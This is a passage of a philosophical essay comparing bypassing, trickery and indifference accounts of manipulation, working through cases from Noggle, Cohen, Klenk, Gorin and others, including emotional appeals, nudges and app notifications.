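Other philosophers suggest that the manipulator hides the *intention*. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, as Iago does. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the method make the intention deniable. But the teenager can't plausibly deny intending to get a phone.

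Researchers also disagree about whether hidden influence undermines its victims' autonomy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that it does, by subverting their power to decide. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it.

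Hidden influences that help people pose a further difficulty. A doctor might slow her speech so that a panicking patient can take in what she is telling him, and this might work without his noticing. Susser and colleagues could reply that the doctor is correcting a vulnerability, since they ask whether nudges (small changes to the setting in which people choose) exploit vulnerabilities or try to correct them. But to judge that she is correcting one, we need some idea of how the patient ought to be thinking, and we can't get that from knowing whether the influence bypasses his deliberation.

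### Non-rational influence and too little reflection

If manipulation doesn't require secrecy, perhaps manipulators let people deliberate but add something that doesn't belong in their deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." The perverting element would be some non-rational influence, which covers open guilt trips as well as hidden music. But much influence is non-rational, including a lot that nobody minds.

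The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), he counted an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) instead describes manipulation as influence that doesn't *respect* that capacity. Neither definition requires secrecy or treats every emotional appeal as manipulative.

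In *Manipulation*, Sunstein gives some cases for testing a definition. In one, a campaign advertisement shows ugly photographs of an opponent over terrifying music, while an announcer reads accurate quotations taken out of context. This presumably fails Sunstein's test, since the advertisement invites voters to recoil before they have considered what the opponent meant. In another, a father asks his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California, mentioning the years he spent raising the child and the chance that he won't live much longer. This case is harder to classify because the child has plenty of time to think it over, and the father's age is arguably a reason to go.

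The amount of reflection that an appeal allows can't alone determine whether it is manipulative. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a burning theatre leaves the audience almost no time to reflect, but doesn't manipulate anyone. If there is no fire, the same shout looks manipulative, although the audience has just as little time to reflect.

Bypassing accounts also leave unclear whose reflection should set the standard. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea complain in *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024) that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. If influence had to engage people's deliberation as fully as an ideal reasoner would want, most ordinary conversation would count as manipulative. But a good deal of advertising would not count as manipulative under a standard based on how much people usually deliberate.

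### Changing how attractive an end feels

The theories so far mostly describe what manipulators avoid. Fischer and Illies try to say what they do instead. They start from an idea in Aristotle and Aquinas that people pursue an end because they think it good in itself, because it is useful for something else, or because it is pleasant. There is a kind of influence to match each. You can give someone reasons why the end is worth pursuing, you can change how useful it is (by lowering a price, for example), or you can make it more pleasant. Fischer and Illies call only the last of these manipulation. In full, A manipulates B if:

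1. A makes B do, desire or believe something that A wants B to do, desire or believe.
2. A does this without force or the threat of it, so that B could have acted otherwise.
3. A does it by actively changing the emotional attraction of some end, so that B is more or less inclined to pursue it.

Fischer and Illies take their main political example from 1990, shortly before the first Gulf War. A sobbing young woman called Nayirah told an informal congressional hearing that Iraqi soldiers had taken the incubators from a Kuwaiti hospital and left the babies to die. The story was false, and it emerged two years later that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, that she had never worked at the hospital, and that a public relations agency was behind the performance. Fischer and Illies count the lie as deception and locate the manipulation in the way the tears and the staging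 worked on the audience's feelings, though most people would say the lie was what made it manipulation. On their view, a true story told in the same way, with the same purpose, would have been manipulative too.

Their definition is deliberately neutral and doesn't imply criticism. A works canteen can display fruit as temptingly as it displays chips, and they call the fruit display laudable. They accept that the definition won't match ordinary usage everywhere.

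On Fischer and Illies's account, almost any emotional appeal that succeeds by making an end more attractive is manipulation, including Noggle's famine appeal and Martin Luther King's speeches. So is putting sugar in children's porridge to get them to eat it. McKenna's neutral-sounding historian is not a manipulator, because they class giving selective reasons as deception. We can use the word "manipulation" this way, but we then need to distinguish manipulation that shows people reasons from manipulation that doesn't.

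The classification also has trouble with Sojourner Truth. When her listeners became indignant, votes for women started to seem just to them, not *pleasant*. Being just is a way of being good in itself, and the classification counts influence of that sort as persuasion. Fischer and Illies admit that reason and emotion aren't sharply separate in real life, and say that a speaker who colours a reason emotionally adds a "manipulative dimension" to persuasion.

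In *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media*, Fischer (2022) still holds that a manipulator must bypass rationality to some extent. He adds that this isn't enough for manipulation, since a liar can do it without affecting anyone's feelings. But if Dow is right that indignation can be a step in someone's reasoning, a speaker can change how attractive an end feels without bypassing reasoning at all.

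### The dilemma about emotion and reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes these difficulties into a dilemma, which a small example illustrates. A boy has taken his sister's bicycle without asking. Their father says, "How would you feel if she took yours?" The boy imagines it, feels bad and puts the bicycle back. The father has appealed to the Golden Rule, and he does not seem to have manipulated his son.

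If bypassing means leaving deliberation out completely, the father did not manipulate the boy, because the boy was thinking. But this definition also excludes Irving and nearly everyone else we would want to call a manipulator. If bypassing means any non-rational influence, Irving counts as a manipulator, but so does the father. The boy already knew whose bicycle it was, and he was moved by a feeling rather than a new fact. Graphic warnings about smoking raise the same problem.

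The obvious solution is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Then the father's question can count as rational persuasion. But Irving's "Think what this will do to your mother" is also an emotional appeal, so we now have to work out which emotional appeals are rational, which is very nearly what we wanted to use the idea of bypassing for.

Dow's conditions and the notions of fit and proportion would help here. The boy's bad feeling fits because he wronged his sister, while Tonya's may not. But then it isn't clear what bypassing adds to the explanation.

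### Making deliberation worse

Gorin's *Election* case raises a different problem for the strict reading. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he strongly doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true. Some conservatives conclude that he is like them and vote for him. It seems plausible that he has manipulated them, yet his plan relied on their reasoning. He wanted them to take his biblical references as a reason to vote for him, and quoting the Bible would have been pointless if they couldn't draw that inference.

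The view that manipulation is hidden influence can explain this case, because Jones conceals his scepticism. But the case shows that influence can still be manipulative when it works through someone's reasoning.

The natural response is that Jones's voters do reason, but badly or from bad materials. In an example from Gorin, officials want a law that will increase their power and enrich their patrons. They make frightening statements through a compliant media, then present the law as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. The citizens deliberate about the law, but because they are afraid, they give their safety too much weight.

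Jason Hanna (2015) builds this into a definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This definition excludes the father's Golden Rule question, which may be a non-rational influence but improves his son's thinking. The Jones example fits a little less easily, because a quotation that supports an inference isn't obviously a non-rational means.

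Massimo Renzo's account avoids that awkwardness. In the 2025 version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) illustrates both. I might play on your insecurity so that you oppose an anti-discrimination policy at work, or I might get you to support the policy only because it will impress your boss.

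Renzo adds that the manipulator has to exploit the target's deliberation. If I hit you on the head, you will also fail to respond to your reasons, but I haven't manipulated you. Tom Sawyer manipulates his friends because they decide for themselves to paint the fence after seeing how much he seems to enjoy it. Because people often act on their emotions, a manipulator may also work by making them feel something that nothing in their situation calls for.

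Another of Renzo's examples shows how far this is from the original idea. Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In one version, Al knows that Clint is innocent and wants him dead. In another, Al has made an honest mistake. Bianca can't tell the two situations apart and reasons the same way in both, but only the malicious Al manipulates her. Her deliberation therefore can't explain the difference, though Renzo can explain it by what Al intends.

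### Which reasons

Hanna and Renzo both need a standard for when someone deliberates or responds to reasons badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many notions of reason, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones, and that the approach is hard to assess until its defenders pick one.

Gorin shows that the choice of standard can matter a great deal. James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. James knows this and presents Jacques with the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. If the reasons that matter are the ones Jacques's own beliefs and values give him, James did nothing to impair his deliberation. But if Jacques had reasons to live that didn't depend on what he believed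 about God, James exploited his failure to see them. Gorin thinks James manipulated Jacques, which counts in favour of the wider standard.

The wider standard, however, can make judgments about manipulation depend on disputed moral questions. Suppose a fundraiser shows a man a vivid and accurate film about a famine, and he gives away the money he had saved for a better car. The film may have made his deliberation worse if only his own interests count, but it probably improved it if moral reasons count too. Whether the fundraiser manipulated him then depends partly on how much he owes to strangers, which people disagree about. The idea of bypassing was originally attractive because we wouldn't need to settle such questions first.

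Renzo could reply that a fundraiser who thinks the man ought to give isn't *trying* to make him fall short. That seems right, but the reply depends on what reasons the fundraiser thinks the man has rather than what reasons the man actually has.

Gorin believes that even the wider standard misses some manipulation. Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To gain your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. You responded to good reasons throughout, and nothing went wrong with your thinking. If you later read about his plan in his journal, though, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. A defender of Renzo's account might say that the man was at least preparing to make you fall short. But in that case his advice was manipulative because of his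 plan, not because of its effect on your deliberation.

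## Trickery accounts: manipulation as inducing unfitting emotions and other mistakes

Trickery accounts hold that manipulating someone means trying to give them a faulty state of mind. Lying is one case, since a liar tries to give someone a false belief. These accounts can also explain what is wrong with a man who gives you good advice for two months so that you will believe a later lie. He is using the advice to win trust he knows he doesn't deserve.

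The best-known version is in Noggle's 1996 article, which starts from eight varied examples of what he takes to be manipulation. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly pay attention only when he steps towards the door, until they have conditioned him to lecture from the hallway. A charity collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries. In Noggle's view, all eight involve someone trying to lead someone else astray.

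To say what counts as astray, he describes norms for three kinds of mental state:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to a belief only if it is both true and relevant to their situation. A manipulator can therefore use a true statement as a red herring, or bury an important fact under unimportant ones.
- Desires should match what a person believes they have most reason to do. Christ believes that he should go on fasting, so Satan is trying to give him a stronger desire to do something else.
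- Emotions should be appropriate to the situation, and they should make things stand out only as much as those things matter to it.

To act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms, or fall further short than they already do. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* gives a slightly different version, which compares how well the person's attitudes meet the norms with how well they would otherwise have met them. This version seems better because it also covers a speaker who keeps a frightened person from calming down.

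### Two ways to mislead with an emotion

Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, but Mary has to cancel. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Noggle counts this as manipulation because the situation calls for sadness or regret, not anger.

Noggle's general rule is that negative emotions suit someone who wants something and believes they won't get it. Both sadness and anger suit Peter by this rule, since he wanted a picnic and isn't getting one. But being angry at Mary also means seeing her as having wronged him, and she had no choice about cancelling. Paul could turn Peter's sadness into anger without saying anything false, perhaps just by sighing and saying, "Well, that's Mary for you."

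In Noggle's other main example, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays. Jill is already worried that her employer may soon lay off a lot of people. Jack reminds her of this to make her anxious, so that he can bully her into visiting his family.

Jill's fear may fit its object, since she might really lose her job and might be as afraid as she ought to be. But her job has no bearing on whose family they should visit, and thinking about it leaves her less attention for things that do. If they were deciding whether to spend their savings on flights, the risk to her job would be relevant, and Jack could bring it up honestly even if it frightened her just as much.

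So an emotional appeal can mislead someone even when the emotion fits its object, if the object is irrelevant to the decision. It can also mislead by making an appropriate emotion too strong, as when Priya's justified concern about blood clots became terror.

### The same method, used for better or worse

The famine appeal works much like Jack's remark, because the speaker uses vivid detail to make the children's suffering stand out more. But she thinks the listener has been giving it too little weight, and she is trying to correct that. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and says such influence is often not immoral. If she gave the same description to stop the listener from asking where the charity's money goes, she would be manipulating him.

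It follows that no technique is manipulative in itself. A psychologist might use conditioning to give patients desires that match their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. Noggle considers this therapy, although Skinner's students used the same technique. Similarly, mentioning a fact can be a useful reminder or a red herring. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer is trying to move someone towards the norms or away from them.

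Trickery accounts avoid the dilemma that troubled bypassing accounts. The father who asked his son to imagine losing his own bicycle was trying to make the boy feel bad in a way he thought the boy should. When Irving knows that Tonya's mother is well and wants Tonya to go abroad, he is trying to make Tonya feel guilt that he knows she has no reason to feel. We can tell the two cases apart without first deciding whether guilt is part of reason or opposed to it.

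The drawback is that we can't recognise manipulation just from what someone said or from its effect. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. Noggle says that to know whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be and already is, and what effect Smith expects to have on him. Noggle concludes that it is better to teach people to examine their own motives than to try to blame or punish manipulators. We know the motives of our friends and relatives best, and with them there are usually better remedies than punishment.

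### Whose standard counts

Paul thinks that Peter has no reason to be angry with Mary, but he might be wrong. Reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, or for hope or worry. A trickery account therefore has to specify whether the standard is the emotion that really is appropriate, the one the target thinks is appropriate, or the one the influencer thinks is appropriate for the target. Noggle chooses the influencer's view and gives two arguments for it.

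One reason is that manipulation should work like lying. If I tell you that a shop is shut when I believe it is open, I have lied even if it turns out to be shut. If I sincerely tell you something false, I haven't lied. Noggle thinks that lying is a form of manipulation, so he wants the influencer's beliefs to determine whether someone has manipulated, just as they determine whether someone has lied. On this view, Paul manipulates Peter even if Mary has secretly cancelled to go to a better party and Peter would be right to be angry.

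The other argument is that there is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. A speaker may not know which emotion is really appropriate, or which one her listener thinks is appropriate, but she knows which one she considers appropriate.

The comparison with lying is convincing about the speaker but leaves out the listener. A speaker who sincerely says something false isn't lying, but he still misinforms the listener, who ends up with a false belief. We use "manipulate" both for what the speaker tries to do and for what happens to the listener. Noggle chooses to use the word in a way that treats the speaker's side as basic.

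The argument about knowing when we manipulate assumes that people know their own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives when she feels they have neglected her. She is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. If so, other people may realise that she is being manipulative before she does. Rules can also be useful even if people don't always notice when they break them, as with rules against careless driving.

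Noggle gives a good example that counts against using the target's view, though. At dinner, two people are competing for a third person's affection. One is a chemist with an annoying habit of getting lost in thought about work. The rival mentions a new finding that bears on the chemist's research, knowing a long silence will follow. The chemist may think the finding is highly relevant and be grateful to hear it. But the rival is trying to distract the chemist from what matters that evening, which certainly looks like manipulation.

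### The sincere racist

Suppose two men give the same speech about a minority moving into a neighbourhood. One believes that residents should be afraid, while the other doesn't but wants their votes. Both audiences end up with the same unfounded fear. On Noggle's view, only the second man acted manipulatively.

Noggle accepts this result. In his view, sincere influence isn't manipulation, even when the speaker is to blame for holding the false view behind it. He treats racism as a separate vice, which calls for refutation and education. He gives much the same answer to Gillian Brock, who suggested a sincere advertiser as a counterexample. He replies that such an advertiser isn't a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar.

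But sincerity doesn't excuse everything a speaker does for a cause. If the racist describes a crime he knows never happened, or tries to make residents more frightened than he thinks they should be, he is manipulating them on Noggle's account too. So is a health official who exaggerates a danger to get people vaccinated, even if she is right that they should be. Noggle allows that it may sometimes be permissible to lead people astray temporarily to bring them to a better state they couldn't otherwise reach.

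Jason Hanna, whose definition in terms of worse deliberation was discussed earlier, prefers an objective standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulation introduces a mental state or reason that is in fact faulty, whether or not the influencer thinks so. The sincere racist would then be a manipulator, because the fear he arouses is unfounded.

An objective standard has the opposite problem, because it can count honest mistakes as manipulation. A mother vividly describes drowning to keep her son off a frozen lake, and the ice turns out to be a metre thick. The boy's fear doesn't fit, so by this standard she may have manipulated him, which seems unfair to her. A defender could instead ask whether the evidence available at the time justifies the emotion. That would probably clear the mother, who had good reason to worry about the ice, without clearing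 the racist. But people, including the racist, would still disagree about what the evidence supports.

Anne Barnhill thinks that we use the word inconsistently on this point, and this seems right. A resident might later complain that the speaker manipulated the whole street, and a neighbour might reply, "No, he believes every word of it," without either of them misusing the word.

Barnhill's own definition differs from Noggle's in other ways. She says manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in that person's self-interest or likely not to be in the present context. This wording requires the influence to succeed, so if Peter ignores Paul and stays merely sad, Paul has only tried to manipulate him.

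The condition about self-interest seems to exclude some harmless cases. Suppose you make a nervous friend a little overconfident before an interview, knowing that it will help her. But people often object to manipulation that is for their own benefit. As the encyclopedia points out, showing that an influence benefits people doesn't settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them. Barnhill's word "typically" allows some beneficial influence to count as manipulation, because a kind of mistake may usually be bad for people even if it helps them on one occasion.

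Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion are stricter than Noggle's test in one respect, because they rule out appeals to emotions the persuader doesn't share. That would be too strict for ordinary life, since a doctor can think a patient ought to be worried without being worried herself.

### Manipulation as causing mistakes

Noggle restated his theory in a 2025 book, *Manipulation*. According to the book's abstract on PhilPeople, manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes, a view he calls the *Mistake Account*. Paul's remark introduces a mistake by leaving Peter with the wrong emotion, and Jack's does so by leaving Jill attending to the wrong thing. The account also covers pressure, which Noggle says works through weakness of will.

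In 1996, Noggle argued that manipulation is bad because it tries to thwart people's goals as rational and moral agents, such as believing what is true and feeling what is appropriate, and so fails to respect them as persons. The book instead argues that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this doesn't explain why manipulation often feels like a violation. The worry seems justified. If a friend accidentally gives you the wrong directions, you make a mistake, but you don't feel violated as you might if you learned that he misled you to keep you from a party.

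Shlomo Cohen is Noggle's most thorough critic. After the two published books on manipulation within months of each other, De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* announced a debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026. Cohen's objections in *An Elusive Concept* seem aimed at Noggle's earlier articles, but most of them also apply to the Mistake Account. He argues that causing a mistake is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

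In one of Cohen's examples of a mistake without manipulation, a passer-by asks Smith, who has woken up in a bad mood, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that it does, but he doesn't want to talk, so he says "No clue!" and the passer-by walks on. Smith has lied, but Cohen thinks it would be odd to say that he manipulated anyone, because he paid almost no attention to the other person. Noggle's claim that every lie is manipulation seems to stretch the word. This doesn't much weaken what Noggle says about emotions, though, since making someone angry or guilty usually takes more attention than Smith paid.

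Cohen also mentions dressing well for an interview, which Noggle himself doubts is manipulation. Cohen concludes that we follow conventions about how much influence is acceptable, rather than holding each other to ideals. These conventions depend on the relationship and the setting. If you try to get a friend to drop everything and join you on an adventure, no general norm determines how much enthusiasm is too much. Noggle could reply that you may still know whether you are exaggerating. But he would have to explain why the interviewee, who may also know that the good impression is exaggerated, isn't a manipulator.

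### Manipulation without a mistake

In Cohen's *Salami* case, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, which would benefit Daphne, rather than A. Gabby is indifferent between the two. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, waits until C seems sensible and argues for that, then does the same for D. Gabby never reasons badly and ends up with an option she was happy with from the start. Cohen thinks Daphne has still manipulated her by making her a pawn in a plan she knew nothing about.

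Noggle could say that Gabby was mistaken about what Daphne intended. Cohen answers that people often keep their intentions to themselves without deceiving anyone, since there is no general duty to disclose them. That seems true of a stranger but less clearly true of an adviser. If Gabby thought that Daphne was simply helping her decide, she was mistaken about something important.

Another of Cohen's cases is closer to an emotional appeal. A beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity. His hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and he would be embarrassed to eat expensive chocolates in front of a poor man, so he gives. Cohen says the beggar has trapped him, although the father acts on his own values and makes no mistake.

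If the father gives because of the contrast between the chocolates and the beggar's need, the beggar has helped him notice something relevant, much as the famine speaker does. It isn't obvious that good timing makes this manipulative. If the father gives mainly because he would be embarrassed not to, the case looks more like manipulation, but then he may also be giving his embarrassment too much weight. The example is convincing partly because Cohen describes both influences at once.

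Cohen also argues that making someone feel guilty can be manipulative even when the guilt is deserved. Societies have norms about who may criticise whom, for what and in what language, and a critic can "rub it in". Noggle's account already covers a critic who tries to produce more guilt than the wrong deserves. If the guilt is in proportion and the critic is only cruel or intrusive, Noggle can call this a fault other than manipulation. He says that people who offer honest counsel may be pushy or cruel.

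Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* presents three further groups of counterexamples, one of which he calls *pressuring*. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Klenk says that Mark isn't trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of any ideal. She may be right to fear that he means it. Noggle's 2025 appeal to weakness of will addresses such cases, but it helps only if Carola is making a mistake when she eats the food, and she may not be.

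In the *paternalizing* group, a school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to choose it. In a later article, Noggle argued that this sort of nudge is manipulative when it makes an irrelevant fact, such as the salad's location, more salient. Klenk also thinks the manager manipulates the pupils, but says that he *aims* to get them to eat salad, not to make them choose badly, and that any irrational response is a side effect. This is a problem for the 1996 definition, which requires an attempt to lead someone astray. It is less of a problem for the Mistake Account as the abstract states it, because an influence can work by causing a mistake that nobody intended.

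Cohen doubts that there is a mistake here, because someone with a short lunch break may reasonably take the first decent thing they see. If he is right, the Mistake Account implies that the manager isn't manipulating anyone, and many people would accept that conclusion.

The third group is *hijacking*, in which a manipulator uses someone's properly working reason or emotions. In one of Klenk's cases, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it, and the voters respond reasonably. Klenk considers the reply that they break a norm against acting on insincere influence, but objects that this is close to circular, because manipulation would then be trying to make people break a norm against letting others manipulate them. A simpler reply is that the voters falsely believe the politician cares. But if she means to keep her promises anyway,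 that belief may not matter much to them, and it is less clear that she has manipulated anyone.

In the other hijacking case, which involves emotion, a politician deliberately makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents. They protest loudly, as he expected, which puts off undecided voters and helps him win. His opponents' anger is fitting because the remarks are sexist, and it may be proportionate too. Noggle could say that the politician wants to mislead the undecided voters, who pay more attention to the protest than to what provoked it. That may well be true, but it makes the voters the victims. If he also manipulated the people he angered, he did it by giving them a good reason to be angry and relying on them to respond to it.

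## Indifference accounts: manipulation as not caring whether influence shows reasons

The politician who angered his opponents with sexist remarks didn't care that their anger was fitting. He wanted a noisy protest, and would presumably have spread a false rumour if that had produced one more reliably. On an indifference account, this attitude makes him a manipulator even if the protesters made no mistake and he didn't want them to make one.

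### From causal levers to recklessness

The idea goes back at least to Claudia Mills's 1995 image of reasons as "causal levers". *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (Klenk 2023) gives an example along these lines. A politician puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up xenophobia, not because it could show anyone why they should vote for him.

Mills defined manipulators as people who offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, and Klenk classes this early view as a narrow version of the trickery account. But her image covers more than her definition. Someone who picks reasons only for their effect will sometimes pick a good one, and it isn't obvious that they stop manipulating when they do.

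Marcia Baron reached a similar view in 2014 by asking about the *mens rea* of manipulation, using the lawyers' term for the state of mind that makes someone guilty of an offence. She argued that it is enough for manipulators to be set on getting another person to do what they want and reckless about how they get it. They needn't intend to mislead anyone, or even realise that they are manipulating. Similarly, a reckless driver who wants to get home quickly disregards the risk of hitting someone, even though he doesn't want to hit anyone.

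Suppose a woman wants her sister to lend her money. She cries, then flatters her sister, then brings up an old favour, and stops when something works. She hasn't thought about which feelings would be fitting and isn't trying to cause unfitting ones. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, this is manipulation only if she is trying to lead her sister astray, which she may not be, but Baron can call it manipulation either way.

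### The politician who argues well

Before Klenk described a politician who defends the environment only to win votes, Gorin gave a similar example of a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most promising way to win. She would have used songs instead if they had won more votes. Klenk (2024) adds in *Rethinking Manipulation* that a political trickster who discovered that voters were rational and fully informed would immediately switch to good arguments, and that we would still have a "lingering sense" that he was manipulating them.

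Gorin argues that manipulative influence fails to track reasons. A thermometer tracks the temperature because it would give a different reading if the room were colder. Similarly, an honest adviser tracks reasons because she would change her advice if she learned that the reasons had changed. Gorin's politician tracks votes instead. She behaves just like the honest adviser while voters reward good arguments, but she would stop as soon as they rewarded something else.

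Some people will not think she is manipulating anyone. The voters heard good arguments and could check them. They had no assurance that she would keep giving them good arguments, but one could call that unreliability instead of manipulation. The case is persuasive mainly to people who already think that manipulation depends on the influencer's motives.

An influencer can be indifferent to whether the result she wants is reasonable for the other person, or to whether her method helps that person see why it is reasonable. Klenk reads Gorin as concerned with the result and argues that the method matters instead. The cafeteria manager who puts the salad first cares about the result, since he wants the pupils to be healthy, but Klenk still thinks he manipulates them. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine may not care about the aims of the people who walk past,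 yet Klenk thinks he manipulates nobody. If indifference to results were enough for manipulation, all influence would be manipulative unless it was altruistic or mutually beneficial.

### Klenk's two conditions

Klenk first set out his theory in 2020 and has revised it several times since. He wants one account of all manipulation, partly for practical reasons. He argues in *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* that if "manipulation" covered several unrelated things, it would be unclear why they should all get the same moral or legal response.

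Klenk gave the fullest definition in 2021. A person aims to manipulate a target if and only if:

1. The person aims for the target to do, think or feel something, through some method.
2. The person disregards whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Nearly every word needs some explanation.

The word *aims* rules out accidents. If your yawn makes someone else yawn, you haven't manipulated them. It also allows for failure. Klenk remarks in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* that there can be very bad manipulators, whose attempts to influence people in this way don't succeed.

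*Method* covers anything someone does to influence another person, including gestures and deliberate silence. Not returning a friend's call can be a method if you do it to make the friend worry. Baking can also be a method. In an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, someone bakes cookies before showing buyers round a house so that the smell will make them feel warmly towards it.

A manipulator can disregard someone's reasons and still plan carefully, as Iago does. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, considers Iago negligent about Othello's reasons because he cares whether Othello sees them only to the extent that this makes Othello behave as he wishes. The disregard can also be unconscious. Klenk thinks that people who sulk or charm their way to what they want are often too absorbed in wanting it to think about how they are getting it.

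*Whatever reasons there are* paraphrases Klenk's "eventually existing reasons", by which he means reasons that may or may not exist. A detergent company can manipulate customers with a video of gleaming shirts when there is no evidence that its product cleans better than others, and the cafeteria manager can manipulate pupils who have excellent reasons to eat salad. In both cases the influencer picked a method without caring whether it would show people a reason.

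*Reveals* is the hardest word. Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act, think or feel as their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. The method needn't be an argument. Klenk's list of possible methods includes words, pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion.

In 2020 the first condition mentioned only behaviour. The addition of "think or feel" matters a great deal for emotional appeals, because there are reasons to be afraid or indignant as well as reasons to act, and a speaker can choose an emotional method because it reveals those reasons. The father who asks his son to imagine losing his own bicycle isn't manipulating him if he chose the question because it will help the boy see why he ought to feel bad. He is manipulating him if he chose it because it always gets the bicycle back into the shed, even though the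 question, and perhaps the boy's bad feeling, would be the same.

Klenk compares manipulation with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called *bullshit*. A liar has to track the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Noggle's manipulator resembles the liar, since he has a view about what the target ought to feel and tries to make the target feel something else. Klenk's manipulator resembles the bullshitter, because he may never have considered what the target ought to feel.

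### Testing a meditation app

We can't observe disregard directly, so Klenk suggests asking what the influencer would have done if things had been different. In his example, the meditation app Headspace sends users notifications called "Mindful Moments", and we ask whether the designers would have chosen them if they had revealed no reasons for being mindful.

By Klenk's definition, "yes" indicates manipulation, because designers who would have sent the notifications anyway didn't choose them for the reasons they reveal. Klenk likewise describes the typical manipulator as someone who would have picked the method even if it had revealed no reasons. The published 2021 article reverses the answers and treats "no" as the sign of manipulation. This must be a slip, because Klenk's example is designers who added the feature to increase engagement for commercial reasons, and they would have answered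 "yes".

Even the right way round, the test can miss indifference. Suppose the app's notification says, "You slept an hour longer on the days you meditated." This is true, and it works because users find it a good reason to meditate. The designer cares only about how often people open the app. If the message had revealed no reason, it wouldn't have worked and she would have dropped it. She therefore answers "no" and passes the test, although she has the same attitude as Gorin's politician.

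Klenk discusses a similar case, in which the nutrition app Cronometer emails new customers that most people who log at least one activity in their first week go on using the app. The email gives customers a reason, and the company probably meant it to. But if giving reasons just happens to be the most reliable way to get people to act, Klenk thinks we should describe the company's intention as making them as likely as possible to act, not as revealing reasons.

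In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk tries to capture such cases with a second test. He imagines that you can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so you would always pass the first test, but Klenk thinks you could still be manipulating him. The second test is whether the chosen method would have revealed reasons. But a proof would have revealed them, so it isn't clear how you would fail this test either.

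A simpler repair is to ask whether the designer would still have chosen the message if it had worked just as well but revealed no reasons. The designer who cares only about engagement would have, and so would Gorin's politician. A designer who wanted users to understand what meditation might do for them would have looked for a different message. This version gives the results Klenk wants, though it may be hard to know what people would have done in a situation they never faced.

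### From careless to indifferent

Klenk first called manipulation "careless" influence, and later also "negligent" influence. He now prefers "indifferent" because, he says, "careless" kept making readers think of lazy people instead of clever schemers.

A second, more important change is that the early versions refer to what the manipulator intends, while the later ones refer to what explains the influence. To count as manipulation in the later versions, the influence must be there to produce some effect, and the aim of revealing reasons must not explain the choice of method. Klenk says that a *function* can provide the explanation where nobody had the relevant intention. His example is a subscription that customers can't easily cancel. The design has the function of locking them in, whether or not any one person intended this.

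Suppose a company's cancellation page shows a weeping cartoon dog. A designer copied the dog from a competitor without much thought, and the company kept it because fewer customers left. No one decided to make customers feel guilty, but the dog is still on the page because guilt keeps people subscribed. On the functional version, it therefore manipulates them. Klenk can apply his view to software in the same way.

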